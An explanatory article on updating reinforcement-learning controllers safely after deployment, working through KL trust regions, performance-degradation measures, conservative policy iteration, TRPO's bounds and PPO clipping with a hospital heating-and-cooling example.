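# Updating reinforcement-learning policies safely after deployment: KL trust regions, offline pretraining and cautious exploration

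## What does it mean for a deployed controller to keep learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. It usually learns in a simulator, where failures do no harm. With live updating, which most papers call online fine-tuning, the controller keeps learning from the data it gathers while operating in a building, a robot or an online service. It can improve on its earlier training and adapt to changing conditions, but it can also get worse, harming the people or equipment it serves until later updates correct the problem or someone switches it off.

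*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) illustrates the problem using a hospital's heating and cooling system. The existing controls waste energy but keep the rooms comfortable. A learning controller could save some of that energy, but leaving patients and staff in cold or stifling wards while it learned how would be unacceptable.

### The hospital controller and its vocabulary

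Every few minutes the controller reads the *state*, a list of numbers such as room temperatures, the weather, the hour and which machines are running. It then takes an *action*, such as changing the setpoint (target temperature) for the chilled water. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane ran in two commercial facilities. Its state was 50 measurements, read every five minutes, and its action was 12 numbers covering setpoints and on/off commands. The controller receives a *reward* after each action. In the hospital, the reward might be a fixed number of points minus a penalty for energy use and a larger penalty for any room outside its comfort range.

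The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning aims to raise the *return*, the total of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor gamma per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) sets gamma to 0.98 for a hotel's cooling valves, with one step every five minutes. At that rate, a reward a little under three hours ahead counts for half as much as an immediate one. Controllers need to look ahead like this because buildings store heat, so cooling a ward before a hot afternoon uses energy now but prevents discomfort later.

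Suppose the hospital controller can either hold a ward's setpoint at night or relax it by half a degree, and it relaxes it 10% of the time. If the expected return is 50 for holding and 52 for relaxing, the policy's average is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 52 = 50.2. An action's *advantage* is how much better its expected return is than the policy's average in that state, so relaxing has an advantage of +1.8 and holding has an advantage of −0.2. A learning step shifts probability towards the action with the positive advantage. In practice the true expected returns are unknown, so the controller relies on a *critic*, a learned estimate of the return that follows a state or an action. If the critic is wrong, the learning step can shift probability towards the worse action.

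To correct its critic, the controller needs *exploration*, which means sometimes taking actions that it does not currently rate best. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the rule-based controller was fully deterministic and did not explore, so many of the recorded actions never varied. Models fitted to those records often ignored the actions and predicted from the state alone. These models had low prediction error but were useless for choosing a setpoint.

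Records from the old controller are *off-policy* data for the new one, because a different policy generated them. *On-policy* data come from the policy being updated, so they describe its behaviour directly. However, they become off-policy after the next update, and they accumulate slowly in a building. Luo and colleagues collected about 300 samples a day.

### Frozen, retrained in batches, or updated continuously

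Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that the common practice is to train a network in a separate phase and deploy it with fixed parameters. Such a controller still reacts to the weather, but its rule for reacting stays the same.

A controller retrained in batches changes at intervals. Luo and colleagues refitted their model each day on all the data collected so far. Ali and colleagues schedule their valve controller to train at two in the morning, when it makes up to 10,000 small updates from recorded data before a new policy can replace the old one. So far their controller has run only in shadow mode, logging the valve positions it would choose while the ordinary controls run the hotel, so its safety in use is less well documented than its design.

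Continuous updating changes the policy after every step or every few steps. In *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) count how many distinct policies a method uses to collect data. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm, collects one sample per policy update, so it uses 100,000 to 1 million policies on standard simulated tasks. If a hospital controller made a decision every five minutes and changed its policy each time, it would go through 100,000 policies in almost a year. Nightly retraining would produce 365 in the same year. Matsushima and colleagues argue that someone must validate each policy before it goes live, because safety guarantees often fail in practice when neural networks are involved. Staff can validate one policy a night, but not one every five minutes.

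Freezing the controller does not solve the problem, because buildings change. Luo and colleagues report that chillers lose capacity as scale and dirt build up, then recover at once after a cleaning, and that temperature sensors drift until a technician recalibrates them. In an experiment in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (2022), a fixed policy trained on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, was carried over to an altered version of the simulation. It did worse there than an agent that learned from scratch. This is good evidence that a frozen policy can become outdated, but it is weak evidence that a hospital should let a controller learn, since an agent that starts from scratch fails a great deal before it succeeds, and in a hospital those failures could harm patients.

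### What live operation takes away

In a simulator, a researcher can reset everything and try again. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the usual benchmarks assume such resets, which the real world does not provide. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes how, in robotics, a bad policy can put a system into a state from which it cannot recover, and how data collection stops while the machine waits for a person to reset it. A hospital cannot be reset either. If the controller lets an operating theatre overheat by noon, it has to cool the room from that point, perhaps under conditions that its training data never covered.

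Failures also have real consequences after deployment. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) observe that a real system has no separate training environment, that there is often only one copy of it, and that exploratory actions are rarely without consequence. But a controller that explores cautiously gathers data that cover fewer states and actions. Each of their simulated experiments ran for 30,000 episodes, which would take a hospital about 82 years at one episode a day.

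*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) control, explains that this is why most building controllers train in simulators. It cites an earlier survey in which only 11% of the studies had reached a real building. But a simulator can be wrong. Ali and colleagues built one from a hotel's records by looking up the most similar past situations. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell when the valve opened, although in the raw data it rose. On some units, the simulator had reproduced the old controls' pattern of opening valves in hot rooms, not the effect of opening a valve. They abandoned it and now train on the recorded data directly. A real trial doesn't remove the problem of the first days either. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim,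 Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long trial of a learning controller in an occupied house and lists safe initialization among the difficulties.

The third loss is the ability to tune hyperparameters by running the whole experiment many times, as researchers normally do. Hyperparameters are settings the designer must choose, such as the learning rate (the size of each update). Wang and colleagues remark that tuning them this way in the hospital would mean trying different settings with patients and doctors in the building.

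Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more realistic tuning procedure. They tuned DQN, a simple and popular algorithm with more than 14 hyperparameters, on only the first 1% of its lifetime, 100,000 steps out of 10 million. On two simulated tasks, catching falling objects and balancing a pole, performance collapsed after the tuning period, whichever of three rules they used to pick the best settings. On the catching task, the short trial led them to a learning rate ten times higher than tuning over the full lifetime did. Engineers running a brief pilot in a hospital could make the same mistake by choosing settings that produce quick early gains.

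One option is to tune hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, in a model built from recorded data. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, using sensor logs from a water treatment plant in Alberta. Models that stitched together recorded transitions generally ranked the learning rates correctly, but two neural-network models did poorly. The agent only predicted sensor readings and did not control the plant, so the harder case, in which an agent's actions change the data, remains open.

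### Measuring how far a policy has moved

If live failures are costly, an obvious precaution is to keep each new policy close to one that already works. That requires a measure of closeness. Most methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the action probabilities of two policies in the same state:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The sum runs over all actions. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Take the ward at night again, and let an update raise the probability of relaxing the setpoint from 10% to 20%:

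KL(old, new) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) ≈ −0.0693 + 0.1060 ≈ 0.037

KL(new, old) = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ 0.1386 − 0.0942 ≈ 0.044

The order matters because each version averages over the actions of the policy named first. The gap is small here, but it can be infinite when the new policy takes an action the old one never took. If the old policy never shuts off a ward's ventilation and the new one does so 10% of the time, KL(old, new) is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, while KL(new, old) is infinite. A limit on KL(old, new) can therefore allow the new action, while any finite limit on KL(new, old) rules it out.

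Setpoints vary continuously, so a policy for them often takes the form of a bell curve (a Gaussian) with a mean and a spread sigma, from which the controller draws its action. Let two such policies have the same sigma and means a distance d apart. At a setpoint x, the logarithm of the ratio of old to new probability density is

[(x − new mean)² − (x − old mean)²] / 2σ²

Averaged over draws from the old policy, the first square comes to σ² + d² and the second to σ². What remains is

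KL = d² / 2σ²

and it is the same in both directions. If the mean setpoint moves from 21.0 to 21.5 °C, the KL divergence is 0.5 when sigma is 0.5 °C, and 12.5 when sigma is 0.1 °C. The patients feel the same average shift of half a degree in both cases. KL measures a change against the policy's own randomness, and has no knowledge of degrees or of comfort.

A designer can use this measure to limit the change in a single update or the total distance from a trusted *reference policy*, often the pretrained one. Limiting only the change per update still lets the total distance grow. If the hospital's policy has a KL limit of 0.01 per night and a sigma of 0.5 °C, the mean setpoint can move by about 0.07 °C each night, which nobody would notice. After 30 such moves in the same direction, it has shifted by about 2.1 °C. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then 9, which is 900 times the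 nightly limit, because KL grows with the square of the distance.

Matsushima and colleagues prove a bound that also becomes uninformative after enough updates. Their method first imitates the policy that collected the data, then takes T update steps, each limited to a KL divergence of δ. In an idealised version of the method, the probabilities that the final policy and the data-collecting policy assign to any set of actions differ by at most an imitation error plus T√(δ/2). With δ at 0.01, the second term alone exceeds 1 at the fifteenth step. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so from that step on the bound excludes nothing.

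A limit on total distance closes that gap, but it also ties the controller to a reference that may go out of date. Ali and colleagues had reason to want such a limit after an early version of their learner, in a sixty-day replay of recorded data, drifted 49 to 90 percentage points of valve opening away from the incumbent controls. The revised learner has a penalty that grows with the squared distance between its action and the deployed policy's, as in the Gaussian formula. They also decided in advance to test whether the median distance from the starting policy stays within 5 percentage points over four weeks. They have not yet published the result.

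### Measuring how far performance falls

KL describes behaviour and leaves open whether the change did any harm. For that, Wang and colleagues define *performance degradation* as

(worst return during live updating − starting return) / starting return

They estimate the starting return by running the fixed policy in the environment before any updates. If the hospital's pretrained policy earns 200 points a day before updating and 130 on its worst day during updating, degradation is −0.35, a fall of 35%. Large falls are common soon after live updating begins, even when the policy was pretrained well.

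The formula needs care outside the simulator because it assumes a positive starting return. Luo and colleagues used negative energy consumption as their reward. With such a reward, a fall in return from −1,000 to −1,300 comes out as +0.3, which looks like an improvement. Dividing by the absolute value of the starting return corrects the sign.

Weather is harder to deal with, since a heatwave can produce the worst day of the year under any policy. When Luo and colleagues compared their controller with the rule-based one, they alternated the two daily, discarded the two hours after each handover, and compared only hours with similar outside temperature and cooling load. A hospital could do the same with a frozen copy of its starting policy. Even in steady weather, daily results are noisy, so the worst of 300 days under an unchanged policy will fall below that policy's average. It is therefore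 fairer to compare the learning policy's worst day with the frozen copy's worst day than with its average. The ratio also ignores duration, so one bad afternoon can score the same as a bad month.

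## Why does a small policy change limit how much worse a controller can get?

Results published between 2002 and 2017 show that limiting the KL divergence between the old and new policies also limits how much return an update can lose. If the new policy almost always chooses the same actions as the old one, it reaches nearly the same states, so its return can't be very different. The limit on lost return depends on the *KL budget*, δ, which is the largest KL divergence allowed in one update. At the budgets engineers normally choose, this limit is mathematically correct but can be larger than the total return the controller could achieve.

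### Comparing two policies through advantages

Let J be a policy's expected return. For any two policies in the same environment,

J(new) − J(old) = average, over runs of the new policy, of A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, and A is the advantage measured against the old policy. The new policy's return is therefore the old policy's return plus the advantages of all the actions the new policy takes. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proves this identity, usually called the performance difference lemma.

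To prove this, let V(s) be the old policy's average return from state s. An action's advantage is the average value of its reward plus γV(next state) minus V(current state). If we discount these terms at each step and add them up along a run, the V terms cancel in pairs. For example, the first step's +γV(s₁) cancels the second step's −γV(s₁). Only the discounted rewards and −V(s₀) remain. Averaged over runs of the new policy, the discounted rewards total J(new) and V(s₀) is J(old), so the sum is J(new) − J(old).

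The identity averages over the states that the new policy will visit, and nobody has data on those until the new policy runs. Researchers therefore usually average over the old policy's states instead. This gives a *surrogate*, an estimate of the new policy's return that leaves out any change in the states it reaches.

A ward with two states, cool and warm, shows how a policy update can go wrong. Suppose the old policy always holds the night setpoint, and the new one relaxes it with probability α at each decision. Relaxing in a cool ward earns 1 point for saving energy and leaves the ward warm at the next decision. Relaxing in a warm ward makes the patients uncomfortable and loses 20 points. Holding earns nothing and leaves the ward cool. Under the old policy the ward is always cool, where relaxing has an advantage of +1, so the surrogate gain is α per decision, which is largest when the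 controller always relaxes.

But after the first decision, the new policy finds the ward warm a fraction α of the time. Its true gain per decision is

α × [(1 − α) × 1 − α × 20] = α − 21α²

This is positive only while α is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the controller relaxes every time, it loses 20 points per decision. The linear term is the gain measured on the states the old policy visits, and the squared term comes from relaxing twice in a row. When α is small enough, the linear term is larger, so small steps are safe.

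### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford wanted to avoid the damage that a full switch to a new policy can do. If a critic's largest error is e and the discount factor is γ, a policy that always takes the action the critic rates best can lose up to 2γe/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that is 198 times the critic's largest error.

Their method, conservative policy iteration, mixes a little of a candidate policy into the old one:

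new = (1 − α) × old + α × candidate

At each decision, the controller follows the candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let Ā be the candidate's average advantage in the states the old policy visits, and let ε be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the candidate has in any single state. Kakade and Langford prove that

J(new) − J(old) ≥ [α / (1 − γ)] × [Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

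The gain, αĀ/(1 − γ), is linear in α. The penalty accounts for the change in which states the controller visits. Until the controller takes its first action from the candidate, it follows the old policy, so the surrogate is correct. The chance that it has taken at least one such action before step t is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ, and after that first action the proof assumes the worst case. Harm therefore requires two candidate actions, one that leads to an unfamiliar state and another that does badly there, so the penalty grows roughly with α² while α is well below 1 − γ.

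In the ward, the candidate always relaxes, so Ā is 1 and ε is 20. With gamma at 0.99, the formula guarantees an improvement only if α is below about 0.026%, or one relaxation in 3,900 decisions. The true threshold is 4.8%, almost 190 times higher.

The full algorithm generates a candidate policy, estimates its average advantage, and stops if that is too small. Otherwise it uses the bound to choose α. With high probability, every update improves the average return from a chosen distribution of starting states, but the method needs to restart the system from those states repeatedly. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that this is a much stronger requirement than learning from a single run that can't be reset, which is all a hospital can offer. They also say that in general an update cannot improve both the average return from the restart states and the return from the states where the system normally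 starts.

### The TRPO theorem

Mixtures are also awkward to run, because after 100 updates the controller would have to keep the original policy and 100 candidates. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) removed the restriction to mixtures by proving a similar bound for any two policies that choose actions at random.

They measure the change by *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If an update raises the probability of relaxing from 10% to 20%, the total variation is 0.1. Let α now be the largest total variation in any state, and let ε be the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. Then

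J(new) ≥ surrogate(new) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

The proof runs the two policies side by side on the same random numbers, coupled so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α at each step. While they agree, they pass through the same states, and the surrogate makes no error. The chance that they have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. The new policy's average advantage in any state has magnitude at most 2αε, because the new policy chooses a different action from the old one with probability at most α, and two advantages can differ by at most 2ε. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αε × [1 − (1 − α)ᵗ]. Adding up the discounted bounds for all steps gives the penalty in the theorem.

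Since the square of the total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, the largest KL divergence in any state can replace α². This leads to a procedure with a real guarantee: choose the policy that maximises

surrogate(new) − C × (largest KL in any state), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

The old policy's score is exactly its true return, J(old), because its surrogate equals that return and its KL divergence from itself is zero. The policy with the highest score therefore scores at least J(old), and its true return is at least its score. So the return never falls from one update to the next.

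With gamma at 0.99, however, C is 39,600ε. Schulman and colleagues say that a penalty this large would make the steps very small, so the algorithm they recommend uses a fixed KL budget instead. It also limits the average KL over visited states rather than the largest, and their theory leaves out errors in the estimated advantages. The theorem therefore does not cover the algorithm that people run.

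### The worst case for a single update

A limit on the average KL divergence is much weaker than a limit in every state. If a state accounts for 1% of the old policy's decisions, its KL divergence can reach 1 while the average stays at 0.01. In *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, Achiam (2016) worked out what an average limit can still guarantee. The result is Proposition 1 of *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which presents CPO, a method that also keeps separate safety costs within limits.

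The argument begins with how far the visited states can shift. Let d be the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. Achiam proves that

sum over states of |d(new) − d(old)| ≤ [2γ / (1 − γ)] × average total variation

In the worst case, all of this shift takes the controller to states where the new policy does badly. Let ε be the new policy's largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any state. The resulting loss is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the shift. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the average total variation to √(δ/2). Finally, the surrogate gain can't be negative, because the update could always have kept the old policy and gained zero. Together these steps give

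J(new) − J(old) ≥ −√(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

This bound limits how much the return can fall in each update, but the return can still fall at every update. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds whichever policy comes first in the KL divergence.

### What the bound allows in practice

Schulman and colleagues used a KL budget of 0.01 and a gamma of 0.99 in their experiments. With these values, the bound permits a loss per update of 0.1414 × 0.99 × 10,000 × ε, or about 1,400ε. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted return lies between 0 and 100, so an update can't lose more than 100 anyway. The bound therefore rules out no possible loss unless ε is below about 0.07.

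The table shows the permitted loss for ε = 1. Its last column shows how far the mean setpoint can move under each budget, calculated from the Gaussian formula with sigma = 0.5 °C.

| KL budget per update | Permitted loss of return | Largest shift in mean setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,400 | 0.07 °C |
| 0.0001 | 140 | 0.007 °C |
| 0.000001 | 14 | 0.0007 °C |
| 0.000000005 | 1 | 0.00005 °C |

Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 cuts the permitted loss only by a factor of 10. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point requires a budget near 5 × 10⁻⁹. A controller updated nightly would then need about 10,000 nights, or 27 years, to move its mean setpoint by half a degree. The guarantee would also cover each update separately, so losses of up to 1 point could add up over the 10,000 updates.

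The weak step is the bound on how much the share of time spent in each state can change between two policies. With a budget of 0.01, that bound is 14, although the total difference across states can never exceed 2. Replacing 14 with 2 lowers the permitted loss to 200ε, but this figure is the same for any larger budget, so it no longer depends on the policies being close. The original bound falls below 2 only when the budget is under about 0.0002.

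Limiting the KL divergence in every state would allow a larger budget. If the largest advantage of any action is 1, the TRPO theorem guarantees that the policy loses at most 1 point with a budget of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly 5,000 times the budget in the last row, but still 1/400 of the usual 0.01.

Long tasks without discounting have the same problem. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the classical bound to language models that produce 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) in a row. With a KL limit of 0.0001 per token, the bound allows an error of about 1,677. The paper calls this vacuous and derives tighter bounds.

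Some recent papers nevertheless describe the guarantee without its constants. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) correctly states that repeatedly maximising the full lower bound, including the penalty, guarantees that the return never falls. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) goes further and claims steady improvement as long as the policy's deviation is "controlled". This is only true if the deviation is small enough for the expected gain to exceed the penalty, and a KL budget of 0.01 doesn't ensure that.

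### Why larger budgets still work

The usual limit on average KL divergence works well in simulation. Schulman and colleagues used TRPO with this limit to train simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, and it solved every task. A closely related method, with a fixed penalty instead of the KL limit, never learned to hop or walk forward. They report that TRPO tends to improve steadily despite its departures from the theory. They also tested a limit on the largest KL divergence on a pole-balancing task, the only one where it was practical. Learning was somewhat slower than with the average limit, but the effect was similar.

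This evidence is hard to apply to a building. The learning curves are averages over five runs, so a sharp drop in one run may not show. TRPO used 50,000 simulated steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the other two robots. Luo and colleagues collected 300 samples a day, and at that rate a million steps would take about nine years.

The bounds are much more pessimistic than the experiments, partly because they assume that the effects of a disagreement never fade. With a budget of 0.01, the new policy can relax about 1% of the time in a cool ward. If it also relaxes 1% of the time in a warm ward, the ward soon recovers and the return rises by about 0.8 points, whereas Proposition 1 allows a loss of about 280.

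Now suppose the new policy still relaxes 1% of the time in a cool ward but always relaxes in a warm one. The average KL divergence is exactly the same, because the old policy never let the ward get warm, so that state has no weight in the average. But once the ward becomes warm, it stays warm, and the return falls by about 990 points. The surrogate doesn't reflect this drop either. Training a neural network on cool wards could easily cause such a change, since it also alters what the network does in warm ones. The worst case can therefore happen, depending on whether the system recovers.

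Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, derive a bound that accounts for recovery from disturbances. They point out that earlier bounds go to minus infinity as the discount factor γ approaches 1, although TRPO and related algorithms perform best with γ close to 1, at 0.99 and 0.995. They replace one factor of 1/(1 − γ) with a coefficient that measures how strongly a disturbance to the visited states persists under the new policy. They also prove that no smaller coefficient would work in all cases at that step of the proof.

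The coefficient is 1 when the ward's controller relaxes equally often in both states, because the ward's next state depends only on the last action. Dai and Gluzman's bound then guarantees an improvement for any α below 2.5%, about half the true threshold. If the bound used 1/(1 − γ) instead of the coefficient, the limit on α would be 0.025%. The coefficient is about 50 for the policy that never lets a warm ward cool down.

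This explains why a larger budget can be safe in a building that recovers from a bad night within hours. Engineers can't calculate the budget from this result, though, because the coefficient depends on how the building behaves under a policy they haven't run yet. The result also holds only for finite state spaces. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that refined bounds of this kind are not valid for infinite state spaces, and room temperatures vary continuously. A loose bound also doesn't prove that a budget is unsafe. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the region covered by TRPO's guarantee shrinks to the old policy alone when gamma is 1, but adds that some larger region may still keep updates stable.

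*Adaptive Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) questions whether a policy needs to improve at every update, and proves that a version of TRPO comes close to the best policy without relying on such improvement. This is a fair point for training in a simulator, but the result is for the best policy found so far, and a hospital bears the consequences of every policy the controller tries.

### What the guarantee assumes

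All these results compare two policies, assuming that the advantages are exact, the environment doesn't change, and the states are ones the old policy visited. Live controllers often don't meet these conditions.

Achiam gives a version of the bound for advantages estimated by an imperfect critic. If no estimate is off by more than c, the errors can reduce the return by up to 2c/(1 − γ) times the average total variation. With γ = 0.99 and a KL budget of 0.01, that is about 14c, on top of the 1,400ε. A smaller KL budget reduces this loss too, which gives some protection against a bad critic. But an update is sure to help only if its estimated gain exceeds both penalties.

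The proof also holds only if the environment is stationary, meaning that its rewards and responses to actions stay the same. No KL limit can prevent losses from a chiller's falling capacity. Advantages estimated from last month's data describe the chiller when it was in better condition, so an update based on them may move the policy in the wrong direction.

Fresh data matter because the bound compares the new policy with the one that generated the data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) derives an exact identity for data collected by a separate policy. In that case, the surrogate estimates the difference in return between the new policy and the data-collecting policy. The correction to this estimate contains products of probability ratios over all later steps, so it can become large in long runs. If the hospital retrains each night on six months of records, the bound compares the new policy with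 a mixture of the policies that ran during those months. The new policy could beat that mixture and still be worse than last night's controller.

### Guarantees when the critic is a neural network

A real building has too many states and actions to store a separate value for each pair in a table. A neural network instead estimates all the values from a limited set of parameters, so correcting one estimate changes others. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that this method, called function approximation, breaks the guarantees behind conservative policy iteration and TRPO, because they need accurate values for essentially every state and action. Even with unlimited data, a network that can't represent the true values can lead to policies that oscillate or get worse.

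Reliable policy iteration looks for value estimates that are safe to trust, even if they are not the closest fit. It accepts a set of estimates only if none is higher than the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action under the current policy. Estimates that pass this test everywhere can't exceed the true returns. The method also never lets an estimate fall from one update to the next, and it raises them as far as it can within these limits. The estimates therefore give a lower bound on performance that never falls. The true return may still drop after an update, but not below this bound.

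A conservative version adds Kakade and Langford's mixture update. Eshwar and colleagues extend the performance difference lemma to inexact values and choose the mixing weight that maximises the resulting lower bound. The extended lemma compares the new policy's true return with the old policy's estimated return. If that estimate is far too low, the new policy's return can exceed it and still be lower than the old policy's true return.

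In a simulated stock-control problem with 50 stock levels and 50 possible orders, reliable policy iteration's estimates stayed below the true returns throughout. Over 500 runs, it also ended with a higher and less variable return than TRPO. But this version needs an exact model of the environment and checks its condition for every state and action, so it can't run in a building.

For larger problems, Eshwar and colleagues penalise violations of the condition in batches of recorded data, but they have not yet proved that the guarantee still holds with this change. On a simulated pole-balancing task, the floor held for 99.2% of training steps, compared with 22.8% for the critic of unmodified DQN. They measured this by running each policy 100 times in the simulator, which a hospital couldn't do on its wards.

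## How do algorithms limit the change, per update and in total?

TRPO sets a KL limit for each update and rejects any step that exceeds it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler and more widely used successor, discourages large changes but can still exceed the limit. Neither limits the total change over many updates. A penalty for distance from a reference policy can limit it, provided the reference stays fixed.

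### One TRPO update

The controller first runs its current policy and records states, actions and rewards. The basic version of TRPO doesn't need to reset the system to selected states, so it can run on a physical system. Schulman and colleagues also describe a version that gets less noisy estimates by trying several actions from each selected state, but it needs these resets.

TRPO then estimates each recorded action's advantage from the discounted rewards that followed it. The surrogate gain is the average over all recorded decisions of

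ratio × advantage, where ratio = new probability of the action / old probability

The old policy chose the actions, and the ratio corrects for this. If the new policy would take an action twice as often as the old one, that action counts double.

TRPO next chooses a direction for the update. The gradient g gives the slope of the surrogate for each parameter of the network, but an ordinary gradient step doesn't account for how strongly each parameter affects behaviour. For example, a controller might set a water temperature with a sigma of 0.5 and a fan speed with a sigma of 0.1. Under the Gaussian formula, the same numerical change in the mean produces 25 times as much KL for the fan speed as for the temperature. If the two slopes are equal, TRPO therefore moves the temperature 25 times as far as the fan speed.

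In general, a small parameter change x produces an average KL divergence of about ½xᵀFx. Here F, the Fisher information matrix, contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence. The direction s that gains the most for a given KL solves

F s = g

and researchers call it the natural gradient. F has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it too big to store for a large network. TRPO solves the equation approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of F with vectors. Schulman and colleagues found that ten rounds were enough.

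TRPO then multiplies s by √(2δ / sᵀFs), which makes the approximate KL divergence equal to the budget δ. The true KL may be higher, so TRPO finishes with a line search, which shortens the step if necessary until the surrogate has improved and the true KL is within budget.

Suppose the policy for the ward at night has one parameter, the log-odds of relaxing the setpoint, ln[p/(1 − p)], with p at 10%. F is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a budget of 0.01 gives a step of √(0.02/0.09), or 0.47. That step would raise p to 15.1%, with a true KL of 0.0113, which is over budget, so the line search rejects it. A step 20% shorter raises p to 13.9%, with a KL of 0.0071 and a surrogate gain of 0.079 points, so TRPO accepts it. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined performance. But the checks on KL and surrogate gain both use the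 recorded data, so they don't test the return that the new policy will earn.

### PPO's clip and its KL penalty

TRPO is complicated to implement, and it doesn't work with networks that share parameters between the policy and the critic. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced it with ordinary gradient steps that pass over the same batch of data several times. Their main version maximises the average of

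min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio is the ratio limited to a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Once the ratio rises above 1.2 for a good action, or falls below 0.8 for a bad one, moving it further in that direction no longer increases the objective.

The other version subtracts a penalty, β × KL(old, new), from the surrogate. After each update, it doubles β if the measured KL was more than 1.5 times a target, and halves β if the KL was less than the target divided by 1.5. The new β applies only to the next update, so if an update moved the policy too far, a live controller would already be running that policy.

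Schulman and colleagues compared these versions on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the best result.

| Limit on the update | Scores across settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.39 | – |
| Clipping | 0.70 to 0.82 | range 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.68 to 0.74 | target 0.01 |
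| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 to 0.72 | β = 3 |

Without any limit, the average score was worse than a random policy's, because of a very low score on one task. The results are good evidence for having some limit but weaker evidence for choosing the clip over a penalty, since changing the clip range altered the score by more than the gap between the best clip and the best penalty. The scores also cover only the last 100 episodes of each run, so they don't show how far returns fell earlier in training, which is what would matter in a hospital.

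### Why clipping does not bound KL

In one recorded decision, the controller relaxed the ward's setpoint, an action the old policy took 10% of the time, and the estimated advantage was +1.8.

| New probability of relaxing | Ratio | Clipped objective | KL(old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 2.16 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.16 | 0.037 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 2.16 | 0.368 |

Above 12%, the objective is flat, so this sample neither pushes the probability up nor pulls it back down. The probability can still reach 50%, because a gradient step that starts just below 12% can be any length, and other samples keep changing the same network. Common optimisers also carry over part of earlier gradients, so the policy can keep moving after this sample's gradient has vanished.

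In *KLip-PPO*, Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove that the clipped objective has the same gradient as a KL-penalised one with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero until the probability ratio leaves the clipping range in the direction the advantage favours, and then takes exactly the value that cancels the sample's gradient. On five simulated robot tasks, the two versions produced indistinguishable learning curves. The result also shows a weakness of clipping, which only cancels the gradient, whereas an ordinary KL penalty grows with distance until it outweighs the advantage.

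Clipping also doesn't directly limit the probability of actions that the controller didn't take. Suppose the old policy holds the setpoint 99.9% of the time and shuts off the ward's ventilation 0.1% of the time. A day's 300 decisions then have a 74% chance of including no shut-off. If they include none and noisy estimates give holding the setpoint a negative advantage, the clipped objective rewards making holding less likely until its ratio reaches 0.8. At that point, the controller shuts off the ventilation 20% of the time. KL(old, new) is 0.22, 22 times TRPO's usual limit, even though every recorded ratio is still within the allowed range.

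PPO often stays closer to the old policy than these examples suggest, but the clip may not be the reason. Schulman and colleagues report a KL of about 0.02 for the first update on a simulated hopping robot, which is twice TRPO's limit but still small. Colletti and Holzinger cite Ilyas and colleagues, who found that auxiliary optimisations in PPO's code, not the clip, kept updates within the trust region. They also cite Engstrom and colleagues, who attributed most of PPO's gain over TRPO to such optimisations. Engineers who write their own PPO for a building therefore can't count on the clip to keep it stable.

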